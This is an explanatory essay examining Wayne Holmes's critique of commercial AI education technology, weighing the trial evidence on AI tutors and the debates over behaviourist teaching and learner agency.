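# Wayne Holmes's critique of commercial education technology and AI hype in classrooms

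## Who is Wayne Holmes, and which claims does he dispute?

Wayne Holmes is Professor of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education at University College London (UCL) and a persistent critic of how companies sell AI to schools. Education technology, or edtech, means the digital products that schools, universities and learners use for teaching, assessment or administration, and a growing share of these products use AI. Promoters say that the software can give every child a personal tutor at little cost and relieve teachers of routine work. Holmes replies that independent research has not established these benefits, that many of the products teach badly, and that they move decisions about teaching from teachers and learners to companies.

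He makes this case as a member of the AIED research community, which he joined in 2015 and which has designed and studied AI systems for learning for some fifty years. He is a social scientist with a background in education, human rights and ethics, and says he is neither a computer scientist nor a cognitive scientist. He holds a UNESCO Chair in the ethics of AI and education, based in Slovenia, and has led a Council of Europe expert group working on legal protections for students and teachers.

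### How his position developed

Ten years ago Holmes co-wrote a report expressing many of the hopes he now questions. In *Intelligence Unleashed*, Luckin, Holmes and colleagues (2016) argued that AI could offer every learner a tutor, since there would never be enough human tutors and nobody could afford them if there were. They expected costs to fall, the systems to spread, and the gap between richer and poorer pupils to narrow. The education company Pearson published the report and employed two of its four authors. Holmes was the second author, after his UCL colleague Rose Luckin. He already had some commercial experience as co-founder of an edtech platform on which students had answered more than 300 million questions.

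Luckin and colleagues were frustrated that so little of the research reached schools. They called the field a cottage industry, regretted that most researchers worked without commercial partners, and proposed that governments and philanthropists guarantee a market for tools that had worked in real settings. But much of the later critique already appears in their caveats. They wrote that AI would not replace teachers, told developers to "start with the learning", and asked for much better evidence from real classrooms. They also worried about who would own pupils' data and that AI assistants might spy on teachers.

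In 2018 Holmes led a study for the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, on the evidence for technology-enhanced personalised learning, which uses technology to fit education to the individual. In *Artificial Intelligence in Education*, Holmes, Bialik and Fadel (2019) called the possibilities "profound yet, for the time being, overhyped as well". They thought AI could transform education, but they asked whether its proponents were promising more than they could deliver and how it would affect students' agency, their power to make and act on their own decisions about learning.

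Holmes (2023) states the critique most fully in *The Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence and Education*. Education International, a federation of about four hundred unions and associations representing thirty million teachers and other education workers, commissioned the report. Holmes describes 24 types of AI in education, from the early years to professional training, and names more than 150 products. He found them by following leads from earlier publications and searching the academic literature and the web. He acknowledges that he could use only sources in English, found very few products from low-income countries, and left out anything without an accessible description.

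Holmes's account of the market is the work of one well-informed reader, written for a client with a direct interest in teachers' jobs. He had written, co-written or co-edited seven of the twelve publications he names as his starting points. This doesn't make the account wrong, and it is good evidence of how varied these products are. But he describes searching for products and states no procedure for finding and grading trials of them, so his repeated remark that evidence is scarce carries less weight than the same remark in a systematic review.

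In *Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education*, Holmes, Arantes and a large group of like-minded researchers (2025) drew on a survey of 185 researchers, educators and policymakers from 56 countries. They argued that AI in the classroom risks reducing education to learning and learning to a transaction, and that AI strengthens markets and surveillance in the wider system. They also addressed the politics of who gets to imagine the future of education and whose voice counts as legitimate. The survey followed an online symposium on critical studies of AI and education, so its respondents were already drawn to the subject. Its results indicate what the critics think, but not how many teachers agree with them.

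His most recent views appear in the European Commission's *Generative AI in education needs media literacy and critical thinking* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. Holmes wants schools to ask whether, when and on what terms to use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) before they ask how to use it, which is the question they tend to start with. He warns that better-off communities may keep their human teachers while others get automated substitutes.

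That warning is close to the reverse of what he put his name to in 2016, which predicted that falling prices would help poorer pupils catch up. Part of the shift reflects changed circumstances. In 2016 the complaint was that good tools never left the laboratory; by 2023, as Holmes put it, they had "escaped", and large companies were selling them. He could consistently want research to reach classrooms and dislike the form in which it arrived. On inequality, though, he has changed his mind, or at least his expectations. He still insists that teachers should decide how to use the tools, and he still demands evidence from real classrooms. He also continued to help study tutoring software. *When the Going Gets Tough* (Grawemeyer, Mavrikis and Holmes, 2022) reported on pupils' views of a fractions program and appeared at the same conference where Holmes challenged the AIED research community to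 rethink its role.

### What the promoters promise

Holmes took his example of the hype from Kai-Fu Lee, the investor and former head of Google China. In a 2021 book written with the novelist Chen Qiufan, Lee described schooling as one-size-fits-all and too expensive to extend to poorer countries with reasonable class sizes. He wrote that AI can "truly equalize education" by freeing courses and top teachers from elite institutions and "delivering AI teachers that have near-zero marginal cost".

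Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more pupil, and for software it can be very low. But equality requires that the software teach well, that poorer pupils have the devices and support to use it, and that richer pupils do not keep getting something better. In the passage, Lee treats low cost as if it ensured all three.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, made a related forecast to the *Guardian* in 2023. As quoted by the American magazine District Administration, he said it ought to be possible, perhaps by the end of the decade, to deliver "a pretty high quality of education to every child in the world". News reports exaggerated this into the end of the traditional classroom, though he did think schools might employ fewer teachers and acknowledged that teachers would have "reasonable fears". According to Fox News, he based the forecast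 on studies in which one-to-one tutoring is two or three times as beneficial as classroom teaching. Those figures are for tutoring in general, and Holmes questions whether software can match a human tutor.

### How the tutors work

The longest-established product is the adaptive tutoring system, which many developers call an intelligent tutoring system. It uses each learner's earlier answers to choose their next explanation, exercise or quiz. Holmes helped to build one called iTalk2Learn, which teaches fractions through a mixture of structured practice and exploratory tasks. He co-wrote a paper describing it, *Talk, tutor, explore, learn*, with Grawemeyer, Gutierrez-Santos and others.

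Holmes and colleagues explained in the 2019 book that a typical system combines a model of the subject, a model of teaching and a model of the learner. Suppose a ten-year-old, Amina, has to add 1/2 and 1/3 and types 2/5 because she has added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. The subject model contains the correct procedure (converting both fractions to sixths to get 5/6) and may contain a library of common mistakes, as the pioneering arithmetic tutor BUGGY did in the 1970s. Amina's answer matches one of these mistakes, so the software lowers its estimate, in the learner model, of her ability to find a common denominator.

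The teaching model chooses the next step. It might show a task with fraction bars, where Amina can see that 2/5 is smaller than the 1/2 she started with, so her total cannot be right. She then answers two more sums correctly, 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 and 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12. The software's estimate of her understanding rises, but two right answers could be luck, so it sets another sum.

One common way of keeping such an estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing. Say the system begins by giving Amina a 50% chance of having the skill. It assumes that a pupil who has the skill still slips 10% of the time, and that a pupil who lacks it guesses correctly 20% of the time. After her wrong answer, the chance that she has the skill is

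(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11%.

Each right answer then raises it, to 36%, 72%, 92% and 98%. If the developers require 95%, Amina needs four right answers in a row before she moves on. (The full method also allows for what she learns between questions.) Holding pupils back until they can demonstrate understanding is called mastery learning. Ryan Baker, writing for the OECD, said that millions of learners now use tutoring systems in mathematics classes.

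Some systems also respond to mood. In a summary that Pearson published, the developers of a fractions tutor reported that a direct instruction or encouragement helped confused pupils more than a general reminder that fractions need the same denominator. Where people have written the three models out explicitly, a teacher can in principle find out why Amina received a particular task. Luckin and colleagues counted this as an advantage over machine-learning systems, whose choices are harder to explain.

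A generative AI tutor is built on a large language model, which is trained on statistical patterns in a huge amount of text and generates its reply piece by piece, according to what is likely to come next. Amina can ask why the answer isn't 2/5 and get an explanation immediately, without anyone having foreseen her mistake. She can also ask for pizzas instead of bars, switch to another language, or demand the answer outright. But the language model alone has no syllabus, standard for mastery or lasting record of her progress. Developers have to add these, and a product may well combine a chatbot with an adaptive system.

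In 2023 Holmes compared text generators to the autocomplete in an email program, picking each likely next word out of a database of billions. The comparison helps, but he is wrong about the database. A language model calculates each word from numerical weights adjusted during training instead of looking sentences up, which is how it can deal with a question nobody has written down before. He also warned that a learner, unlike an expert, will not notice when the output is wrong. Models have become far more accurate since then, so the warning applies less to primary-school fractions than it did.

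His objection in the interview with the European Commission depends less on error rates. He argues that calculators and interactive whiteboards were clearly tools, whereas companies design generative AI to feel conversational and confident, and people trust it more than they should. Developers are trying "walled gardens", in which the model draws on approved curriculum material. Holmes acknowledges that these are safer but notes that they still depend on the same underlying models.

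### Three kinds of tool, and four charges

Holmes and Tuomi (2022) drew up a typology of AI systems in education in *State of the art and practice in AI in education*, and a year later Holmes used it to sort the systems by whom they serve. Student-focused tools include adaptive tutoring systems, chatbots and programs that mark essays, and they attract most of the money and excitement. He thinks each tends to replace something a teacher does. Teacher-focused tools, such as those that find resources or help with marking while leaving the judgement to the teacher, are much rarer. He does not count student products that merely add a teacher dashboard. Institution-focused tools handle timetables, recruitment and exam surveillance, and identify students at risk of failing. They are the least visible, and he thinks they may eventually do the most good and the most harm.

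Holmes warns that there are too many different products for anyone to make general claims about whether AI in education works or is safe. A head teacher cannot use a trial of an algebra tutor to judge an essay-marking tool. The warning applies to critics as much as salespeople, and Holmes does not always follow it himself, as when he writes that companies "inevitably" put profit before efficacy and safety.

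Holmes makes four main criticisms. First, there is little independent evidence at scale for the benefits that companies claim. Such evidence would come from robust studies with many learners in ordinary settings, not run by the developer or seller. Second, many products automate primitive teaching methods. Third, personalised learning, as companies practise it, isolates pupils and steers them towards the same outcomes, reducing their agency and what they learn from one another. Fourth, commercial firms gain control over what and how students learn, and over the data students produce, while teachers become operators of the technology.

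Holmes does not ask for a ban on AI tools in classrooms. In 2023 he wanted teachers to have the training and authority to decide whether to use them, and which ones. In the 2026 interview with the European Commission, he advised slowing down, doing more research, and giving schools practical guidance, including on when not to use generative AI.

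## Is there independent evidence that AI tutors improve learning?

For each type of tool, Holmes's 2023 report lists the "potential benefits" that developers claim and the "evidenced benefits" that have "robust, independent evidence at scale" behind them. Developers claim that adaptive tutoring systems improve results, personalise learning, give immediate feedback, increase engagement and reduce teachers' work. Holmes finds very limited evidence for any of these benefits, even though adaptive tutors have attracted more research and money than any other kind of AI in education.

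Researchers have published thousands of studies of tools they developed themselves. But Holmes writes that almost all the research on adaptive tutors consists of small academic studies or work that companies did for marketing. He acknowledges some large independent studies in the United States, but objects that they usually compare a single tool with "business as usual", which he takes to mean no tool at all.

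Holmes reasonably asks for independent, large-scale evidence that pupils learn more, since a developer can choose a flattering test or an unusually keen school, and small studies produce erratic results. But he applies the standard rather mechanically, even to claims that are easier to check. Anyone can find out whether a program gives immediate feedback by typing in an answer. He also makes much the same remark about text-to-speech tools, and nobody needs a large trial to know that a blind pupil benefits from hearing the page.

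### Compared with what?

Suppose pupils who use a maths program for a year finish, on average, 0.20 standard deviations ahead of pupils who had normal teaching. This effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the standard deviation is 15 marks, the program's users are 3 marks ahead on average.

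If a third group had spent the same extra time on paper exercises and finished 0.15 ahead, the software would have added only 0.05, or three-quarters of a mark. The company could truthfully advertise the full 0.20, but extra practice on paper would have produced three-quarters of that gain.

The comparison with business as usual still has some value. A head teacher deciding whether to buy the program wants to know if pupils will do better than they do now, and paper exercises are no use if pupils won't do them. But the trial can't show that the AI caused the gain, which is usually the claim the company uses to sell the program.

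The stricter comparison also requires a much larger trial. A simple trial needs about 400 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.05, it needs about 6,300 in each group, and more if the researchers assign whole schools instead of individual pupils.

### The older tutoring systems

Holmes's description of the evidence as "very limited" seems inconsistent with the research on tutoring systems from before generative AI. Benedict du Boulay's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Classroom Assistant* combined the results of several meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). Pupils using the systems finished 0.47 standard deviations ahead of pupils in conventional classes across 182 comparisons, but 0.19 behind pupils with one-to-one human tutors across 18 comparisons.

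A gain of 0.47 would lift an average pupil above about two-thirds of the comparison group. But du Boulay notes that the meta-analyses share some studies, and he weighted them by number of comparisons, not number of pupils. One of them, by Kulik and Fletcher, found smaller gains on standardised tests than on tests designed to match the software. Another, by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, looked only at school pupils and found a gain of just 0.09. Kulik and Fletcher attribute that low figure to the inclusion of simpler programs, so the size of the benefit in schools is disputed.

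VanLehn's 2011 meta-analysis bears directly on Holmes's complaint about comparison groups because it separated programs that check only the final answer, which need no AI, from programs that check each step of the working, which do. Given the equation 2(14 − x) = 23 + 3x, the simpler kind checks only whether the pupil enters x = 1, while a step-by-step tutor can detect a mistake in multiplying out the bracket. Compared with no tutoring, checking answers had an effect size of 0.31 and checking steps had one of 0.76. In direct comparisons, the step-by-step programs led by 0.40. Holmes wants this kind of direct comparison, and the result favours the AI, but it rests on two studies.

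The best test of his standard is the trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra that Pane and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2014. According to du Boulay, they matched 147 schools in seven states into pairs and gave half of them the tutor for two years, while the others taught algebra as before. Teachers chose how to fit the software into their lessons, and generally didn't follow the developers' recommendations exactly.

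In the first year, the tutor made no significant difference. In the second, the estimated effect size in high schools was 0.21, with a margin of error running from almost zero to about 0.4. The estimate for middle schools was similar, at 0.19, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study meets Holmes's definition of evidence because it was independent and involved many learners in ordinary classrooms. But it also has the weakness he describes, because it can't separate the effect of the AI from the changes that teachers made around it.

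Holmes gives ASSISTments, a maths platform, as an example of an adaptive tutoring system. Jill Barshay notes in *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026) that it produced strong results from small amounts of practice, which teachers assigned and the software marked instantly. Instant marking and a teacher's choice of problems may explain much of that success. "Very limited" is a defensible description of the independent evidence on the older systems as a whole, but a few of them have more evidence than Holmes's summary suggests.

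### The averages for generative AI

Many meta-analyses of generative AI report large benefits. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?*, presented in April 2026, found an average effect size of 0.69 on learning. It covered 56 studies with 5,215 participants, about 93 per study, so it mostly summarises the small-scale research that Holmes distrusts.

Holmes has good reason to doubt the evidence. František Bartoš and colleagues, in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than others. The results also varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to how well any particular tool works. One meta-analysis of ChatGPT has been retracted. A critic called its contents recycled "junk science" in comments published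 by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covered ten studies of programming education and found an average gain of 0.14. The margin of error ran from −0.18 to 0.47, so the result is compatible with modest harm or a substantial benefit.

Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University started with more than 800 papers relevant to schools for their review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 measured the effect on pupils in American schools. By November, the Stanford AI Hub for Education (2026) had 52 papers with strong causal evidence in its update of the review, and five of the new ones studied pupils in American schools. The researchers still called the evidence sparse and warned against generalising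 from it.

The two reviews also have somewhat different implications for what schools should buy. In March, Fesler and colleagues thought that tutors with built-in teaching safeguards showed more promise than general-purpose chatbots. Erica Meltzer (2026), reporting on the November review in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, wrote that most AI tools do not help students learn and that general chatbots sometimes do as well as educational products. If that holds, a school needs a good reason to pay for a specialised product.

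### What happened in the trials

Khan Academy released its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low of the University of Toronto tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, with pupils who were behind in maths and had an extra lesson each day. In *One Click Away* (2026), they report that random assignment to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. They estimate a gain of 0.14 for a pupil who took part actively all year.

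The gains resemble those that earlier studies found for Khan Academy practice without AI. Barshay (2026) concluded in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the tutor "didn't add anything". This is slightly too strong, because the trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the comparison is with different pupils in different studies.

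Barshay also reports that pupils in the comparison group often used other online programs, such as IXL and Zearn. Business as usual now includes such tools, whereas Holmes assumed it meant using none. Khan Academy was therefore compared with its competitors as well as with ordinary remedial teaching, which makes a small gain more impressive.

Ninety-six percent of the pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many had tried to get answers from it and lost interest when it offered hints and questions instead.

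Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, praised the study and told Barshay that he did not regret releasing the tutor before knowing whether it worked. He said the early release had done no harm and had helped his organisation improve the tutor. The current version appears automatically when a pupil gets a problem wrong, so the trial may understate what it can do. Still, schools had the product for three years before they had this evidence, the order of events that Holmes objects to.

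The University of Maryland's provost asked for a trial of the university's own AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In a study of 2,379 undergraduates, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned instructors to add the assistant to their courses or teach without it. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

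The fall in grades is hard to explain when so few students used the tool. Kathryn Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that just 15% of students in the study used it. If the whole loss fell on them, their grades would have dropped by roughly 1.2 to 2.5 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. The range depends on whether the 15% is a share of all students or only of those with access. The tool's presence may have changed how whole classes worked, since participation in online course activities also fell sharply. Or, with only 30 instructors to divide between the groups, the groups may have differed by chance. The trial justifies the university's decision to hold off, but it is weak evidence that AI tutors generally damage learning.

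The most favourable of these trials is *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, in which Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested Google's tutoring model on Eedi's maths platform with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who worked with the model did at least as well on every measure as pupils who chatted with human tutors, a far more demanding comparison than business as usual. But the trial was small, and the companies ran it themselves. Expert tutors also checked every message before it reached a pupil, so the trial is better evidence for giving tutors an AI assistant than for leaving a child alone with one.

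Usage figures can also make a tutor look more effective than it is. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equated this to about three months of extra learning. But keen pupils may practise more and score better with or without Goblins, so Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial.

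### What happens when the AI goes away

In *The False Promise of AI in Classrooms*, a video from about 2025, Holmes said that students who use a large language model probably learn more quickly, but that when they lose access to it, they learn less well than students who never had it.

Holmes describes a real finding, but he leaves out the difference between a plain chatbot and an AI tutor with safeguards, which is the main point for a school choosing between them. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the research, which includes a 2025 experiment in Turkish school maths by Bastani and colleagues, access to general-purpose AI can improve students' work while they have it and weaken their later work without it. Safeguards designed for tutoring, such as giving hints instead of answers, may reduce the harm.

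He is also too generous in saying that students learn more quickly with the AI. Suppose that Amina gets nine out of ten fraction sums right with a chatbot's help and four the next day without it. Only the second score measures what she has learned, because the first includes the chatbot's help. To know whether the chatbot helped or hurt her learning, researchers need to compare the second score with that of a similar pupil who practised alone.

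Fesler and colleagues found the same pattern across the stronger studies, with clear gains while the AI was available and mixed results when students worked independently. Those mixed results are less negative than the general loss that Holmes describes. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that AI tutors can improve learning under the right conditions, but found few studies that tested whether students remembered the material later or could apply it to new problems.

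### Is the output weak?

In the same video, Holmes called the quality of these models' output "very, very weak". This is wrong about current models, at least for school mathematics. In the Google and Eedi trial, the supervising tutors approved 76.4% of the model's messages after changing at most two characters, and models have improved since. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published by Cambridge University Press & Assessment in December 2026, described AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate.

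The same study found it less effective than one-to-one human tuition. A tutor needs to help pupils find the answer as well as know it, and *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reported that one AI tool had struggled to give students high-quality feedback.

Developers can fairly reply that trials always test old technology. The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, and the Khanmigo trial used the 2023 version. Better models may well give better hints. But the problem in Tennessee was that pupils didn't want the hints. A more capable model won't necessarily change that, and it will also be better at doing their homework for them. Holmes's argument would be stronger without the remark about quality, because his case for trials doesn't depend on the models being bad.

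### Do trials measure the right things?

England is about to run many more trials of education technology. The government is spending £24 million on testing it in more than 1,000 schools and colleges, and ministers hope that AI tutoring will reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. Sandra Leaton Gray (2026), a professor of education at UCL, fears in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession* that the programme will answer the wrong questions. She accepts that trials can show whether a product improves a chosen outcome. But she argues that the choice of outcome is "never neutral", and that a focus on measurable improvement pushes aside questions about childhood, relationships and inequality. She wants to know how children's development is affected when they no longer have to do a task themselves.

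Part of this is an argument for better trials. Liu and colleagues recorded students' participation in their courses as well as their grades, and asked whether they still took questions to their instructors. Students who used the assistant were more likely to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. Researchers can also follow pupils for longer. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, identifies the lack of long-term research as the main gap in the evidence, since short studies cannot distinguish finishing a task more easily from a lasting change in how a child thinks. But even a ten-year trial would not settle how much a school should value independence or friendship against a few more marks in maths.

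Holmes can consistently demand trials and doubt that they measure everything important. If a company says its tutor raises maths scores, maths scores are the right test of that claim, but a tutor that passes may still be bad for children in other ways. His position would be unfair only if no result could count in a product's favour, and he comes close to that when he asks for large independent studies and then discounts the American ones because of their comparison groups. His position would be stronger if he said in advance which comparison and how large a gain would satisfy him.

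## Do these products build in behaviourist teaching and neglect the learner's agency?

Holmes also objects to how the products teach, regardless of their effect on test scores. He writes that most commercial adaptive tutoring systems take "a behaviourist or instructionist approach", spoon-feeding pupils information while protecting them from failure. Behaviourist teaching uses small steps, immediate feedback and rewards for correct responses. The Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner built machines to teach this way in the 1950s.

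### Skinner's teaching machine

In 1953 Skinner visited his daughter's maths class. The education writer Audrey Watters says in *The Engineered Student* that he was bothered because some children finished early and fidgeted, others got stuck, and nobody would find out which answers were right until the teacher returned the marked work the next day. A few days later he had built a wooden box into which a child inserted a card with a sum on it. The child moved two levers to set the answer, and a light came on if it was correct.

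*Teaching Machines* (Skinner, 1958) described a later model for older students. It held a disk with 30 questions, or "frames", and showed them one at a time through a window. The student wrote an answer on a paper strip and lifted a lever, which moved the answer under a transparent cover and revealed the correct one. If the two matched, the student pushed the lever sideways and that frame did not come back. The student repeated the remaining frames until none were left.

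Most of the teaching came from the order of the frames. Skinner used six frames to teach children of about nine to spell "manufacture". The child first copied the word, then filled in the part it shares with "factory", and then the part it shares with "manual". The next two frames each left out one letter in two places, first the a and then the u. Finally the child wrote the whole word in a sentence about chair factories, probably having made no mistakes in any frame.

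Skinner wanted every step to be so small that the pupil could always take it. He rejected multiple choice because he wanted pupils to recall an answer, not just recognise it, and because he thought plausible wrong answers strengthened bad habits. But he did not want pupils to learn arithmetic by rote. They were supposed to work out 9 × 7 = 63 by subtracting one seven from ten sevens.

Skinner expected teachers to complain that this was too easy and that children learn to think by struggling. He replied that students who come through difficult lessons may simply have been better students to begin with. That is a good reply, but he had little evidence that his own method worked. Nearly 200 students at Harvard and Radcliffe completed about 1,400 frames each. They reported learning more with less effort, but he did not examine them on the material. Sidney Pressey, who had built teaching machines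 in the 1920s, had already warned him that his own students learned quickly on the machine but seemed to have retained almost nothing when he reworded the questions a week later.

### How close is the likeness?

An adaptive tutor also divides a subject into small units, corrects each answer immediately and does not let the pupil move on until she succeeds. Holmes thinks this kind of teaching prioritises remembering over thinking and knowing facts over questioning them. Watters writes that education technology "has never entirely broken" from the foundation Skinner laid.

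These products differ from Skinner's machine in important ways, though. His machine gave every pupil the same frames in the same order, and only the pace and the repeats varied. A tutor that traces Amina's 2/5 to a particular misunderstanding about fractions depends on a model of how she is reasoning, which is a cognitivist idea, whereas Skinner preferred to focus on behaviour. But a product that gives pupils four answers to click on falls below Skinner's standard, because he insisted that they compose the answer themselves.

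So small steps and quick feedback are not enough to show that a product is behaviourist. Holmes acknowledges that researchers have often based their tools on cognitivist or constructivist ideas (constructivist teaching has learners build their understanding through inquiry, discussion and problem solving). He criticises "most" commercial systems as behaviourist but gives no count. He lists more than forty adaptive tutors, most of them by name only. They include Carnegie Learning's products, which grew out of research in cognitive psychology, and Inq-ITS, in which pupils form hypotheses and run virtual science experiments.

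Two exceptions don't refute Holmes's claim about most products. To test it, researchers could sample products, weighted by how many pupils use each one, and work through the same topic in all of them. They would record whether pupils compose their answers, explain their reasoning, can follow a wrong idea far enough to see why it fails, and have any choice about what to do next. Without such a count, the claim is an informed impression. Baker gives it some support in his chapter for the OECD. He writes that a considerable amount of computer-based learning still replicates traditional drill and practice, although the best systems go well beyond it.

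### Two routes to one test

Holmes's criticism of personalised learning would apply even to a product with excellent teaching methods. In his video on AI in classrooms, he said the tools may give each student an individual pathway, but "they're all designed to take everybody to the same end point".

Suppose Amina and her classmate Daniel start a unit on adding fractions. Daniel gets eight out of ten in the opening quiz, so the software skips the fraction bars and gives him 15 harder sums, which take him an hour. Amina gets three out of ten. She spends four hours on 60 tasks, with fraction bars, hints and a lot of repetition. On Friday they sit the same test and both score nine.

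Neither Daniel nor Amina chose the topic, the order of the tasks or what would count as success, though the company can fairly say that it taught them differently. Daniel has noticed that drummers divide a bar into halves, quarters and eighths, and he wants to write a rhythm. Amina wants to explain the fraction bars to a friend who is still stuck. The software doesn't use either idea, because neither affects the test.

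Holmes draws on the philosopher Gert Biesta, who distinguishes three purposes of education. Qualification gives pupils the knowledge and skills to do things, such as adding fractions. Socialisation brings them into a community and its ways of living, and Amina would get some of it by helping her friend. Individuation, which Biesta usually calls subjectification, helps them to become "more autonomous and independent in their thinking and acting", as Daniel might by pursuing his rhythm. Holmes argues that AI in education has concentrated on qualification and almost entirely ignored the other two.

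For Holmes, real personalisation would help each student achieve their own goals, and in 2023 he thought no AI system came anywhere near this. He singles out a modest tool called SCOOT for leaving students in control. The student enters a topic, chooses a human tutor from a list with ratings from earlier students, and gets 20 minutes of help. AI is used only to connect the student with the tutor. SCOOT was not generally available.

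Other researchers share his concern about agency. Viberg, Poquet and colleagues (2025) warn that new technologies may shift control away from learners unless designers deliberately protect learners' agency, particularly if prediction, compliance or efficiency takes priority over choice and expression. In *Control vs. Agency*, Mishra, Henriksen and colleagues (2025) trace the tension between the two through the history of AI in education, starting long before chatbots.

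But governments and exam boards set the common end point, not software companies, and Amina and Daniel would face much the same test with a human teacher. There are also good reasons for having one. A ten-year-old who is allowed to give up fractions may find many courses and jobs closed to her later, and the children most likely to give up are often those with the least help at home. If the tutor takes up three hours of the school week, teachers still have plenty of time for discussion, friendship and drumming, but Holmes's objection becomes much more serious if it takes up most of the day. In either case, he is right that companies offering an individual route to a fixed goal should not describe it as if the learner had chosen the goal.

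### The dispute among researchers

Holmes took his complaint to AIED researchers at their conference in Durham on 30 July 2022, where he and Judy Kay of the University of Sydney chaired a panel, *The Coming of Age of AIED* (2022). In the opening statement, he wrote that as many as thirty companies with multi-million-dollar funding were now selling products based on the field's research, and that critics accused AIED of "perpetuating poor pedagogic practices". He asked whether researchers should carry on as before or seek a new role addressing pedagogy, ethics, human rights and social justice.

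One of the panellists, Benedict du Boulay of the University of Sussex, had answered much of this three years earlier in *Escape from the Skinner Box* (2019). He was responding to critics who dismissed tutoring systems as "a retrograde behaviourist technology". He argued that the systems offer a much wider range of teaching methods than the critics claim, and that teachers widen it further by deciding how to combine a system with other class activities. For instance, a teacher might follow half an hour of individual practice with a group discussion of the mistakes everyone made.

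The panel led to a special issue of the field's journal, "AIED: Coming of Age?", with fifteen opinion pieces. In his contribution, published in August 2023, du Boulay argued that the provocation confused the research community with the market. He called the implied claim that researchers had championed poor pedagogy "just wrong". Their first system, Scholar (1970), did little more than ask and answer questions about geography. They have since built systems in which pupils learn from worked examples, critiquing or discussion, or by teaching the material to a computer character. Some researchers even confuse learners on purpose by presenting contradictions, a method very different from Skinner's.

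Du Boulay has an interest here as secretary and treasurer of the AIED society. His list also shows what researchers have built, which may be very different from what schools buy. But he is right that the Durham statement blurred this distinction, which Holmes drew clearly in his own report that October. Du Boulay also accepted that there were legitimate concerns about commercial products, "possibly" including their pedagogy, so he and Holmes disagree less about the products than their tone suggests.

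They do disagree about who should deal with them. Du Boulay pointed out that a small academic society can hardly regulate a market when governments are finding it difficult. In his preface to the issue, Holmes said he was not criticising the community's work to date, but he wanted researchers to ask at the start of a project how companies might misuse the results. He also asked whether personalised tutoring was an ethical ambition at all. That question goes well beyond poor commercial practice, and du Boulay's list of teaching methods doesn't answer it.

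The *Special Issue on Artificial Intelligence in Education* also included a commentary by Peter Brusilovsky that presented learner control as compatible with AI. Researchers have been working on learner control since the 1990s. ELM-ART, a tutor for the programming language LISP, shows learners its estimate of what they know and lets them correct it. InterBook colours links green if the learner seems ready for the page and red if not, but lets the learner open either. If Amina's tutor had these features, she could tell it that she already understood common denominators, or try a red page because it looked interesting.

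This answers the charge that adaptive software must take decisions away from pupils, but it gives them much less control over the purpose of the course than over the AI. Amina could choose how to work through fractions but could not decide to study something else.

### Is constructivist teaching better?

Holmes wants designers to move from didactic teaching, in which knowledge passes one way from teacher to student, to constructivist methods. He treats this as part of designing AI ethically. But there is a long-running dispute about whether constructivist methods work better.

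In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argue for explicit instruction, in which the teacher explains and demonstrates a method before pupils practise it. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a beginner who must discover how to add 1/2 and 1/3 may use up her attention on the search and learn little about the method. A worked example spares her that search. The advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as pupils become more expert.

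Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that good inquiry teaching includes a great deal of guidance. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Louis Alfieri and colleagues found that explicit instruction beat unassisted discovery by 0.38 standard deviations, but that discovery with suitable support beat other kinds of teaching by 0.30.

Holmes does not want to leave children to work everything out for themselves, so these results are not a problem for him. The constructivist software he describes gives adaptive feedback, and his own iTalk2Learn included structured practice. But he is wrong to make the choice of teaching method an ethical principle. Whether beginners learn more from a demonstration or an investigation is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the pupil and the topic. He expects companies to produce large independent trials, yet he cites none when he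 recommends constructivism to them.

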